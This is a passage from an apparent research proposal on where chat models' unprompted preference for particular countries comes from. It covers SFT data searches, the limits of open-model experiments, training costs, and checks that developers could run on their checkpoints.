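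**4. Data search.** Counting references to Japan in the SFT and preference data can't prove that those references affect the model. But if hardly any SFT answers choose Japan unprompted, SFT examples are unlikely to be the source of the bias. The search provides the weakest evidence of the four, but it should come first because the edits depend on it.

### What only closed laboratories could test

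An experiment on small open models can show that a cause is enough to produce the preference in those models, but not that the same cause operates in a commercial chatbot, whose pretraining text, paid writers and raters may all differ. Only the chatbot's developer can remove examples from its training data and retrain it.

The same applies to some models with public weights. Anyone can fine-tune Qwen's base model, but only Alibaba can check whether particular examples or raters made the chat version mention China so much more often. Training large models is also expensive. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of one 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million, so eight would cost about $22 million, and the largest commercial models are beyond any academic budget.

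Developers could run the CROQ questions on the checkpoints they already have from each stage and release the country counts, without retraining a model or publishing their data. They could also repeat SFT once without the examples that choose a country unprompted, which would test the most direct way SFT could install the bias in a model that people use.
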